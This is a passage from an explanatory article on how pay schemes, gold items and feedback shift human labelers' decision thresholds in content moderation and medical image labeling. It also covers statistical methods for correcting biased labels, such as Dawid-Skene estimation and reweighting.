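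Confidence ratings shifted along with the answers. The length at which people felt least sure differed by about 7 to 10 pixels between the two penalty schemes, even when they rated their confidence after answering. An employer therefore can't find out whether a bonus has changed labelers' impressions by asking how sure they are. It might be better to ask them how hostile some posts seem, without tying their pay to the ratings.

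The sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and the length of a line has little emotional meaning. The experiment can't show whether someone who applies a strict policy for a year comes to see ordinary rudeness as abuse.

### When equal payoffs produce unequal thresholds

Neither the rewards so far nor the ideal thresholds depended on who was being judged. People can still hold one group to a different standard, as the shooter task shows. Correll, Park and colleagues introduced this simple video game in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). Black and white men appear holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and the player has a fraction of a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot".

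Players earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for failing to shoot him. They earned 5 for not shooting an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting him. The right choice was therefore worth 50 points more than the wrong one when the man was armed, and 25 more when he was unarmed. Since half of the men of each race were armed, a player trying to maximize their score should have shot anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of being armed, whatever his race.

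Under a tight time limit, players shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, and failed to shoot armed white men more often than armed Black men. This pattern suggests a lower threshold for shooting Black men rather than a difference in how well players could tell armed men from unarmed men. In a separate community sample, Black and white players showed similar levels of bias in their response times, which suggests a shared stereotype rather than hostility toward another group.

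Players lost points by applying a double standard, but they still applied one. A bonus for labelers could easily leave a double standard in place too. If they have a c of −0.2 for one group and +0.2 for another, and a bonus lowers both by 0.3, the gap is still 0.4. Training may do more to reduce the gap. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues found that members of the public used a lower threshold for Black men but police officers did not, although race still affected how quickly the officers responded. Officers differ from the public in more than their training, so the comparison is only suggestive. Labelers have more time than players do, so we can't tell from the game how large a double standard to expect in their work.

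### From words and dots to policy labels

Some evidence suggests that these results would carry over to labeling. Similar shifts appear with words, faces, dots and lines. Frithsen and colleagues found that students who moved their thresholds further in a memory test generally did so in a visual test as well, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.64 after one outlier was removed. The security patrol resembles moderation more closely, because students had to weigh harm to the innocent against the danger of missing someone. Among 44 students who did both the patrol and the cash version without feedback, the story moved c by 0.90 and the money moved it by 0.95. Explaining clearly why one error is worse might therefore shift thresholds by much of the amount that a bonus would. However, another group, which received feedback after every answer, responded more to the money (a shift of 1.61, against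 0.99 for the story).

The biggest difference is that whether a word was on the list is a matter of fact, while whether a post is bullying depends on a rule that labelers may misunderstand or disagree with. When a bonus changes their answers, they may have moved their thresholds, but they may also have learned more about the rule or guessed what the person who wrote the answer key would say. In the study of wheelchair access, a bonus raised accuracy only among people who had the full rules. A labeler who believes a post is harmless may also be less swayed by a bonus than a student who has no opinion about whether "table" was on the list.

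Comparing opposite reward schemes also exaggerates the shift in threshold an employer could expect. Participants saw the higher reward switch from one answer to the other, which draws attention to the rewards. An employer would normally introduce one scheme and keep it, so the threshold might move about half as far from its usual position.

Even half of the movement in the word experiment, a change in c of −0.28, would matter. Suppose labelers with a d' of 2 and a neutral threshold handle 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 violate the policy. If a bonus moves c by that amount, they will catch about 117 more violations and wrongly flag about 617 more harmless posts. Tests on paid labelers are needed to show whether they would move that far, but the direction is fairly safe to predict. An employer who sets unequal rewards without checking them against the policy's cost ratio could make the labels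 worse.

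## Setting pay, feedback and quality checks

A pay scheme can favor "yes" or "no" answers even if nobody designed it to. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies that hired crowdworkers to make decisions with help from AI. Fifty-two of them paid bonuses, usually for performance, which was usually measured by accuracy. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts, and only 12 studies discussed how incentives might have affected the results.

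### What common pay schemes reward

A piece rate pays a fixed amount per post, so it rewards speed. By itself it favors neither answer, but a labeling tool may demand extra work after a "yes", such as choosing a category or writing a reason. Suppose a correct answer is worth b to the labeler and the extra work costs t in lost time. If a post has a probability p of violating the policy, "yes" is worth p × b − t and "no" is worth (1 − p) × b. "Yes" therefore pays only when

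p > 1/2 + t/(2b)

If b is 10 cents and t is 2 cents, the best threshold rises from 50% to 60%.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found an effect of this kind among 2,784 people, who each checked ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one wrong, and they marked fewer figures wrong than the others did. They missed more errors but challenged fewer correct figures, as people with a higher threshold would. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the difference in how people judged the figures.

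A crowdworker whose work is rejected loses the payment and gets a lower approval rating, which can also keep them from getting later jobs. The safer answer depends on how often the requester checks each kind of answer. If reviewers check a share Y of the "yes" answers and a share N of the "no" answers, and reject every mistake they find, a worker who wants to avoid rejection should say yes only when p, the probability that "yes" is correct, is greater than Y/(Y + N). If a team reviews 20% of flagged posts, perhaps because their authors appeal, but only 5% of the rest, the threshold is 80%.

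Paying labelers for agreement rewards them for predicting what their colleagues will say. A labeler who recognizes the coded insult in the earlier example, which most colleagues miss, earns less by flagging it. This pulls everyone toward the pool's usual threshold, even if that threshold is wrong.

A leaderboard rewards annotators for their rank. If rank depends on accuracy, a leaderboard encourages the same answers as an accuracy bonus, though annotators who are far from winning a prize have little reason to care about their rank.

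### Why paying for accuracy rewards "no"

An accuracy bonus pays the same for a correct "yes" as for a correct "no", which sets the cost ratio, k, at 1 whatever the policy says. Suppose 10% of posts violate the policy, the policy's k is 4 and labelers have a d' of 1.7:

| | Follows the policy | Maximizes accuracy | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | +0.48 | +1.29 | none |
| Violations missed | 35% | 67% | 100% |
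| Harmless posts flagged | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 92% | 90% |

A labeler who follows the policy exactly is less accurate than one who labels posts without reading them. If the team paid a bonus for 90% accuracy, only the second labeler would earn it.

Penalties don't solve this if they are the same for false positives and false negatives. One scheme in Kaur's review paid 5 cents for a right answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. A right answer was therefore worth 7 cents more than a wrong one on both positive and negative items, so the best threshold didn't change.

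### A labeling contest with rare positives

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Gunnar Epping and colleagues tested two remedies on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images. (Epping and one co-author list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.) The 290 contestants judged whether each white blood cell they were shown was a "blast", a cancerous cell.

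A third of the images were gold items, and contestants learned the right answer after each of these. The rest were the images that the platform wanted labeled. The researchers randomly divided the app's users among four versions of the contest, which differed in whether 20% or 50% of the gold images were blasts and in whether contestants answered yes or no or gave a probability with a slider. In all four versions, 20% of the images that the platform wanted labeled were blasts.

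The contest ranked the yes-or-no group by accuracy on the gold images. It ranked the others by a quadratic score, under which people do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. First place won $30, and the prizes fell to $1 for eighth to twelfth place. Everyone else earned nothing, and people had to label at least 200 images to qualify for a prize.

Contestants couldn't recognize a gold image before answering, so they had to treat all images alike. Changing the mix of gold images therefore changed both which threshold won prizes and what contestants learned from the feedback about how common blasts were. The experiment can't separate these effects, but a team that changes its own gold items will get both.

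When half of the gold images were blasts, contestants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, and the two error rates were much closer together. The table shows what happened when only 20% of the gold images were blasts:

| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer (yes/no or probability) | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person's probability, recalibrated | 58% | about 3% |
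| Nine yes/no answers combined | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine recalibrated probabilities, averaged | about 55% | under 3% |
| The same average, recalibrated again | about 9% | about 3% |

The midpoints of the ranges in the top row give a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about +0.4. The most accurate threshold would have been about +0.9, so these contestants, like the participants in laboratory payoff studies, moved only part of the way toward it. If they had responded fully to the prizes, they would have missed more blasts.

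### What recalibration does

To recalibrate a probability p, Epping and colleagues replaced it with a new one, f, using

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α × ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Here α makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. A team estimates both numbers from the gold items, whose correct labels it knows. In one set of averaged labels, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. If α is 1, a β of about 1.7 raises an estimate of 36%, the middle of that range, to 75%.

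Recalibrating each person separately increased misses. Epping and colleagues suggest that the method can overcorrect when positives are rare and is unstable when each person sees few gold items. A contestant who labeled 200 images would have seen about 67 gold images, only 13 of them blasts.

Accurate probabilities may also explain the higher miss rate. If only 20% of cells are blasts, a person with a d' of 1.5 and perfectly accurate probabilities would give about 58% of the blasts less than a 50% chance of being blasts. The study counted an image as a blast only above 50%, so this person would miss all of those, which matches the study's result.

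Averaging the estimates of nine such people doesn't solve the problem. If 20% of cells are blasts and nine people independently give a cell a 40% chance of being one, their combined evidence is much stronger than any one person's. The estimate should therefore be higher than 40%, but the average is still 40%. Recalibrating the average corrects for this, and it cut the miss rate from about 55% to 9%.

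Asking labelers for probabilities also lets the team choose the threshold. If k is 4, the team can count every image above 20% as a blast without asking labelers to change anything. If half of the gold items are positive but only 20% of the queue is, the gold items will make β too high by ln(4), or about 1.4, so in principle the team should subtract this before applying the formula to the queue.

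The researchers then trained neural networks on the labels and tested them against the true answers on new images. With 20% blasts among the gold images, networks trained on combined yes-or-no answers missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% that their training labels missed. Networks trained on averaged probabilities missed fewer, and those trained on the twice-recalibrated labels missed the fewest and gave much more accurate probabilities than the others. Every network's probabilities were still less accurate than its training labels, so a team that needs reliable probabilities should check the classifier's output as well as the labels.

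The study covers one yes-or-no task with clear answers, so its results may not carry over fully to disputed posts.

### When voting adds to the misses

Epping and colleagues also reanalyzed laboratory data in which students labeled the same kind of cells. The students knew what share of the cells were blasts and got no feedback during the main test. In the group where 10% were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes missed more.

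If each voter independently has a probability p of being right, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If voters are independent and each is right with probability p, their majority vote is right less often than a single voter whenever p is below one half. With a p of 48.9%, a majority vote among three voters is right 48.4% of the time, and among seven voters 47.6%.

The loss is small on average, but majority voting makes the more common answer to a particular image even more common. If 70% of people miss a blast, a majority of seven will miss it 87% of the time, and if 30% miss it, the majority will miss it 13% of the time. For students who saw 90% blasts, voting increased false alarms instead. In the less extreme conditions, it reduced both misses and false alarms. A team should therefore check its labelers' miss rate on gold items before paying for more votes.

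### What feedback teaches about prevalence

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested feedback without prizes. They paid 25 people without medical training by the hour to label blood cells, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Each time, half of the cells were blasts at first, and then only 20%. When blasts became rare, feedback made people more lenient, but without it their thresholds barely changed. Medical professionals showed the same pattern, though the effect of rarity was smaller.

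The effect also lasted. Twelve of the 25 had the feedback session first, and they started the next session with a c of about +0.9, although half of the cells were blasts again. They were no less lenient at the end of that stage, because they were not told that blasts had become common. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found that people stayed more lenient after feedback on rare positives. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of identity checks, found that feedback shifted thresholds when matches and mismatches were unequally common, and did not recommend feedback as a way to reduce misses.

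Feedback can reduce misses if the gold items include enough positives. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and others in which people searched for rare targets without feedback. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to say a target was present, and the change persisted after targets became rare again. A labeling team could begin each session with a short practice round that includes many positives and gives feedback.

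Half-positive gold items aren't neutral, however. If labelers earn the same for every correct gold answer and respond fully to their pay, a gold set with a share g of positives makes them act as if the cost ratio were

k = g/(1 − g) × (1 − q)/q

where q is the prevalence in the queue. When half of the gold items are positive, this k is 4 at a prevalence of 20%, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. The gold share that matches a policy's k is

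g = k × q/(k × q + 1 − q)

With a k of 4 and a prevalence of 10%, about 31% of the gold items should be positive. People usually respond only partly to such a change, so this share is a starting point, and the team should measure c again afterward.

The mix within each group also matters. If half of the gold posts from group A are violations but only a tenth of those from group B are, labelers can earn more by requiring less evidence to flag a post from group A than one from group B. A team that wants labelers to apply one standard of evidence should use the same mix for both groups. Epping and colleagues also advise keeping a separate set of gold items for monitoring that matches the queue's real prevalence and gives labelers no feedback.

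### Designing gold items

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modeled a company that pays a bonus to labelers who do well enough on n gold items. If labelers' effort were fixed, the company could quickly become almost certain who deserved the bonus by adding gold items. But a careful labeler who is almost certain to pass can put in less effort and still pass, so effort falls toward the pass mark. As a result, the variance in who gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to

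1/√(n × ln(n))

By this rule, increasing the number of gold items from 25 to 100 divides the variance by about 2.4. A team can't fix a low pass mark just by adding gold items.

The theory implies that gold items should have clear answers and look like ordinary items. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, to find candidates. They chose the pairs with the most confident predictions and suggest that experts check the selection. In most of the six datasets they examined, the predictions matched human labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth.

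They then tested 90 online labelers. Some had these realistic gold items mixed into their work, while others had obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Labelers who got every realistic item right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who made a mistake, and the obvious checks produced a smaller gap. Realistic gold items therefore seem better at identifying careless labelers, but the comparison is weaker evidence that they make labelers more careful.

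The model also assumes that good labeling depends only on effort, not on a separate threshold. Clear gold items work well for checking effort. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for example, used four test questions on which earlier labelers had strongly agreed. Measuring thresholds requires a second set made up of borderline items, as with screening tests. Basing pay mainly on the clear set is fairer, because experts are more likely to be wrong about borderline items.

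### Do bonuses work outside the laboratory?

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online raters whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest, raters were 68.9% accurate with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.30).

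The bonus may have changed which sentences people got wrong. On sentences the AI had misjudged, accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it (p = 0.049). The overall figures imply that accuracy on the other sentences fell slightly with the bonus, from 71% to about 70%. With a p-value so close to 0.05 and many comparisons in the study, the improvement on misjudged sentences could easily be due to chance. The results also don't separate false sentences that raters accepted from true ones they rejected, so we can't tell whether the raters' threshold moved.

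Experience seems to have helped more than the bonus. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after many had practiced similar tasks, accuracy on these sentences was 74.1% without a bonus. Different members of the pool may have taken part, so practice may not explain all of the gain.

In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants £0.75 on top of their £1.95 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to how often people challenged a figure. It was worth only 7.5 pence per person on average, and many may have thought they had no chance. The difficulty of the task is another likely reason, as in the study of wheelchair access. Participants caught 82% of simple mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they had to understand the rules to spot.

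Both bonuses rewarded overall accuracy, so they don't show whether paying labelers more for one kind of correct answer shifts their thresholds. There seems to be no published field test of this with people who apply a content policy.

### A pay example

Suppose an audit finds that labelers with a d' of 1.7 have a c of +0.68, while the policy calls for +0.48, again with a k of 4 and a prevalence of 10%. The team wants to lower c by 0.2 by raising what is at stake on violating posts. For someone who responds ideally, the stakes must rise by a factor of

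exp(d' × 0.2) = exp(0.34) = 1.4

A ratio of 1.4:1 is therefore enough. But people who make only 29% of the ideal shift, like the students in the word-memory experiment, need exp(0.34/0.29), or about 3.2:1. At that rate, an ideal responder moves by about 0.7. The table shows the result for 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 violate the policy. Total harm counts each miss as four false positives:

| Response to a 3.2:1 bonus | New c | Misses | False positives | Total harm |
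|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.68 | 431 | 570 | 2,294 |
| 29% of the ideal shift | +0.48 | 355 | 830 | 2,250 |
| Ideal shift | −0.01 | 194 | 1,811 | 2,587 |

Moving a labeler exactly to the target reduces total harm by only 2%, because small errors in threshold do little harm. Overshooting does much more. The ideal responder now acts as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false positive. If the pool contains equal numbers of all three kinds of labeler, the bonus raises total harm by about 4%.

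A uniform bonus is therefore a poor way to make small corrections. It also moves labelers who were already at the target. It makes more sense when nearly everyone is far off in the same direction and clearer guidelines haven't helped. Even then, the team should start with the ratio that suits an ideal responder, here 1.4:1, because labelers who respond less strongly than that won't overshoot. The team can then measure each labeler's c again before deciding whether to raise the ratio.

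### Feedback for individual labelers

Individual feedback can make strict labelers more lenient and lenient labelers stricter, while leaving alone those already near the target. In the pay example, a labeler at the target would miss 35% of violations and flag 9% of harmless posts. A manager could show each labeler their own rates beside these, and a few posts that illustrate the difference.

Such summaries can have a strong effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which people who received exaggerated summaries emphasizing their misses became too ready to say yes, reversing the usual effect of rare targets. Accurate summaries should be less likely to cause this overshooting, but managers should still remeasure thresholds afterwards. A summary that shows both error rates also avoids the long run of correct "no" answers from which labelers learn to expect few violations.

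The main obstacle is measuring each labeler's c precisely. With 50 gold items, half of them violating, its standard error is about 0.22, twice as large as in the earlier audit with 200 items. Feedback based on an apparent gap of 0.2 would therefore lead some labelers to shift their thresholds in the wrong direction.

Individual feedback seems better than an unequal bonus for correcting a few labelers, but this conclusion is based on arithmetic and on experiments with medical images. A direct comparison of the two, using the same labelers and policy, would be more convincing.

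### How labelers can game the rules

An unequal bonus can reward people who don't read the posts. Suppose half of the gold items are violations and a correct "yes" earns 3.2 times as much as a correct "no". Someone who flags everything earns 76% of the maximum, while a careful labeler with a d' of 1.7 and a neutral threshold earns only 80%. The team can prevent this by paying the bonus only if the false-positive and false-negative rates are both below a limit.

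A low minimum number of items can also reward raters for stopping early. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters qualified for the bonus if they rated at least six sentences with at least 80% accuracy. A rater who is right 67% of the time has a 36% chance of qualifying after six sentences but only a 5% chance after 40. Scoring every rater on the same number of items removes the advantage of doing less.

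An "unsure" option needs its own reward. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) paid 10 cents for a correct answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "unsure", partly to discourage guessing. But anyone slightly more likely to be right than wrong still gains on average by answering. The bonus also couldn't fall below zero, which protected base pay but removed the penalty for wrong answers for anyone with no bonus left. If "unsure" earned 4 cents, people would do best to answer only when they were at least 70% sure.

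The same study made people wait before answering, for a time based on the length of the text. This prevents them from clicking through immediately, but doesn't ensure that they read the text. Labelers may also learn to recognize gold items, especially if the items repeat or feedback reveals which ones they are. Liu and colleagues warn that a small gold set is easier to exploit, and suggest using between a few tens of items and a hundred. Replacing the items regularly also helps.

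### Fair pay and disclosure

At 10 cents a post, a labeler who spends 20 seconds on each earns $18 an hour, while one who spends 45 seconds earns $8. James warns that flat rates underpay slower or more careful people, and recommends setting a fair hourly rate from measured completion times and paying more for complex items. If posts in one dialect take longer to understand, a flat rate also encourages labelers to rush them, which lowers d' for posts in that dialect.

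A bonus should come on top of fair base pay. Refusing to pay labelers because they are strict or lenient treats a difference in judgment as bad work, and the gold answers may be wrong instead. Labelers should be able to challenge a gold answer, particularly if they know a dialect that the experts don't. Successful challenges also improve the gold set.

Labeling companies seem to publish little about how they pay. The prize list for DiagnosUs is an exception, and it appeared in a research paper. Reporting is incomplete even in research, where eight of the 97 studies reviewed by Kaur and colleagues didn't mention incentives and only five discussed how the incentives had been explained to participants.

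Someone who commissions labels can write a contract that requires the vendor to disclose the pay and typical time per item, any bonus formula and the reasons for rejecting work. The vendor should also report the share of positives among the gold items for each group, and what feedback labelers receive. It should record the dates of any changes so that an auditor can check whether labelers' thresholds moved when pay changed.

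## Correcting labels already collected

New guidelines and pay rules improve only future labels. A team can repair an existing biased dataset in several ways, but the methods that need less new information require more assumptions about how the labels went wrong. Relabeling is the most expensive method and requires the fewest assumptions. Dropping or reweighting labelers requires records of who labeled what, while statistical models of labelers' errors need several labels per post. Adjusting how the model is trained requires only the labels and each post's group, but it relies on assumptions that nobody can check from those data.

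### Relabeling a sample

The sample should be random within each group and include posts the original labelers didn't flag, because relabeling only flagged posts would reveal false positives but no misses. The new panel should include people who understand each group's way of speaking, and it shouldn't see the original labels.

Comparing the old and new labels gives a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F for each group. The earlier formula for a classifier's score, F + (H − F) × p, then works in reverse:

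p = (score − F)/(H − F)

In the example where a strict labeler handled all of group A's posts and a lenient one handled all of group B's, a 50% chance of a violation corresponds to a score of 62% in group A and 38% in group B. The team could use those two scores as cutoffs without retraining. The share of positive labels is 43% in group A and 19% in group B, but applying the formula to these shares gives a true prevalence of 20% in both groups.

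The formula assumes that labelers err equally often on all of a group's violating posts, and equally often on all its harmless ones. In practice they err mostly on borderline posts. Separate cutoffs also require knowing each post's group when the classifier runs, and the law may restrict using group membership in areas such as lending. The alternative is to retrain on corrected labels, keeping part of the relabeled sample for testing.

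A team that can relabel only a small share of its data can use software to help decide where to start. Parikh and colleagues use confident learning, which trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. A label is suspect if the model confidently predicts a different one. They then compare how many labels are suspect in each group, and in which direction those labels seem to be wrong.

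They developed this version for image outlines and describe its results as proxies, because the model can be wrong too. If most of a group's labels share an error, the model will probably learn the error, and its predictions will match the wrong labels. The method is therefore better for choosing what to relabel than for declaring a dataset unbiased.

### Dropping or reweighting labelers

Dropping labelers whose thresholds are far from the policy's target is simple, but it could remove most of a group's labels if one of those labelers supplied them. Reweighting adjusts for the labelers' thresholds while keeping their labels.

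In the earlier case, the strict labeler handled 80% of group A's posts and 20% of group B's, which made group A look worse (39% of posts flagged, against 24%). In group A, the team could count each of the strict labeler's posts 0.625 times and each of the lenient labeler's 2.5 times, so that each labeler accounts for half of the group's total weight. With the weights swapped for group B, both groups would have 31% positive labels, the same as if the posts had been split evenly between the labelers.

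Weighting 1,000 posts this way leaves about as much information as 640 unweighted posts would give. The method works only if each group's posts were assigned to labelers at random, and it can't help if one labeler handled all of a group's posts.

### Estimating each labeler's errors

When several people have labeled the same posts, a team can estimate their error rates without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. It has four steps:

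1. Guess the true label of every post, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each labeler's hit and false-alarm rates.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each post is a violation.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and stop when the numbers barely change.

Step 3 can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that works equally well for posts. Suppose 20% of posts are violations, and three labelers judge one post:

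| Labeler | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| Ben | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| Cleo | 90% | 20% | No |

If the post is a violation, Ana and Ben are right and Cleo missed it. Multiplying the prevalence by the chance of each answer gives 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If the post is harmless, the same calculation gives 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three said yes.

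To see the whole loop, suppose three labelers with a d' of 2 and thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 all label the same 1,000 posts, of which 200 are violations. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote flags 244 posts, and the method starts from there:

| | First estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 24% | 20% |
| Strict labeler: hits, false alarms | 94%, 27% | 93%, 31% |
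| Middle labeler: hits, false alarms | 86%, 11% | 84%, 16% |
| Lenient labeler: hits, false alarms | 65%, 4% | 69%, 7% |

The final estimates match the labelers' true rates, though a real sample would add some random error. If only the lenient labeler left a post unflagged, the estimated probability that it is a violation starts at 100%, drops to 76% after one round and ends at 57%. The team can convert the final rates into d' and c for each labeler, and run the method separately for each group to look for a double standard.

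The method also lets a team learn from labelers it might otherwise drop. In this example, a yes from the lenient labeler raises the odds of a violation about tenfold, while a yes from the strict one only triples them. But a no from the strict labeler is strong evidence that a post is harmless.

Two labelers aren't enough on their own, because their answers supply only three independent numbers and the model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two rates per labeler). *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used two language models as labelers, started the process from 400 human-labeled gold items. Most labelers must also be better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many give deliberately wrong answers, the model can't identify the true answers.

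### A separate threshold for each labeler

Dawid and Skene's model treats all violating posts as equally easy to recognize. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) instead builds signal detection theory into its model, so that images differ in the strength of their evidence and each labeler has their own d' and threshold. Its threshold measure is the same as c.

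The model alternates between estimating the evidence in each image and estimating the labelers' skills and thresholds. Welinder and colleagues checked it on 180 pictures of tilted ellipses with known answers. Twenty people had judged whether each ellipse was more vertical than horizontal, and the model estimated their skills and thresholds accurately.

The model can also use more than one scale of evidence. In another test, 40 people per image looked for ducks in 240 photographs. Some labelers counted only ducks, some also counted grebes, and others counted grebes and geese as well. The model identified these three groups from the yes-or-no answers alone. It labeled 75.4% of the images correctly, against 68.3% for a majority vote, a difference of 17 images. Another model, which accounted for labeler skill and image difficulty but not for thresholds, labeled 60.4% correctly.

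### When the whole pool makes the same mistake

Both models learn from disagreement. Suppose all three labelers use a threshold of 0.5 and get the same impression from every post. They flag the same 43% of posts, so Dawid and Skene's method estimates a prevalence of 43% and perfect accuracy for everyone, even though the labelers wrongly flag 31% of harmless posts. Further rounds don't change these estimates.

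Shared strictness causes this failure only when labelers also tend to make their false alarms on the same posts. If three equally strict labelers made their false alarms on different posts, the method could, with enough data, estimate that each flags 31% of harmless posts. The key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that labelers' answers are independent once the true label is known. But real labelers often find the same posts confusing. Passonneau and Carpenter report, for instance, that people marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones.

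A misunderstanding shared by all annotators can be impossible to detect from the labels alone. Suppose 100 of the 800 harmless posts are greetings in a dialect that nobody in the pool understands, and everyone responds to them exactly as they would to insults. The labels will look just like those from a competent pool that saw 300 violations instead of 200.

Welinder's version can't detect shared strictness either, for the same reason as the Rasch model. It relies instead on its starting assumptions that half of the images are positive and that thresholds are scattered around the neutral point, so it will tend to estimate that a uniformly strict pool is neutral.

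### Reweighting the training data

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, proposed a correction that needs neither expert answers nor labelers' identities. It leaves every label as it is but makes some examples count more than others in training. For a group with a correction of λ, the weights are

positive examples: exp(λ)/(1 + exp(λ))

negative examples: 1/(1 + exp(λ))

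λ starts at 0, so all examples count equally. If the trained classifier flags the group's posts more often than average, the procedure lowers λ and retrains the classifier, repeating until the rates match. When λ is −1, the group's positive examples get a weight of 0.27 and its negative ones 0.73.

The team has to decide in advance what fairness rule the true labels obey. In the version above, the rule is that every group has the same true prevalence. The method also assumes that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows, so the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every post in a group. Jiang and Nachum prove that if both assumptions hold, training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of posts.

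The researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits by changing 20% of the training labels to "2". Accuracy was 88.2% without a correction, 96.2% with reweighting and 97.9% with the true labels. But they had given the method the true proportion of 2s, which was 10%, and a moderation team seldom knows the true rate for each group.

Misplaced thresholds also don't fit the second assumption well. According to the formula for strict labelers, posts with a 10% chance of being violations get positive labels 37% of the time, which multiplies their odds by 5.3. For posts with a 50% chance, the factor is only 1.6, so no single λ can correct both.

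If true prevalence differs between groups, reweighting creates errors. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,000 datasets with correct labels. They used an older scheme by Kamiran and Calders, which makes group and label unrelated in the weighted data. In one condition, a minority making up 20% of the data had a prevalence of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. The scheme gives the minority's positive cases a weight of about 0.79, as if some of them were mistakes.

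The classifier missed 36.8% of the minority's true cases, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of that narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Jiang and Nachum's procedure might do more damage here, because it keeps adjusting until the rates match, while the older weights only halved the difference in how often the classifier flagged each group.

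Reweighting can still help if the difference in prevalence comes from the labels. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may record less often in minority patients because they screen those patients less. The same weights would then raise a risk estimate that was too low. A team therefore needs evidence of true prevalence before reweighting, and a relabeled random sample is the most direct source.

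### Two warnings about trusting biased labels

Two studies from the early 2020s examined what happens when fairness methods treat biased labels as correct. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) looked at active learning, in which software chooses which items people label next. One test used 1,471 tweets and labels that were biased against African American English (AAE). As the software acquired more labels, the accuracy gap between dialects shrank when measured against the biased labels but grew when measured against more reliable ones. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on few examples hasn't yet learned the labelers' double standard.

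The biased labels also made the classifier look more accurate on AAE than on the other dialect, when it was actually less accurate. Software that gathers extra data for whichever group has the lower measured accuracy would have helped the wrong group. The method that looked fairest among the five ways of choosing tweets was the least fair.

The researchers deliberately created a worst case by keeping only one of the roughly ten labels on each tweet, the one from the annotator most biased against AAE. Their "reliable" labels came from the same 25,000-tweet collection in which Sap and colleagues had found that tweets resembling AAE were more often labeled offensive. The test therefore shows that more data can widen a gap, but not how often it does. The 2026 experiment with altered face outlines found the same divergence, also with bias that its researchers had created.

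In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2023), Liao and Naghizadeh asked whether a fairness rule still holds in reality when a firm enforces it using biased labels. Their results are more mixed than the paper's warning about "more severe unfairness" suggests. In one experiment, they treated a set of credit records as accurate, then lowered Black borrowers' recorded chances of repaying, as if a lender had wrongly marked some reliable borrowers as unreliable.

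Rules that required equal approval rates or equal hit rates still held on the true data. Under a rule that required equal false positive rates, the gap in those rates rose from less than 1 percentage point to about 4. But without a fairness rule, the firm would have rejected every Black applicant even at fairly low levels of bias, and all of the rules prevented that.

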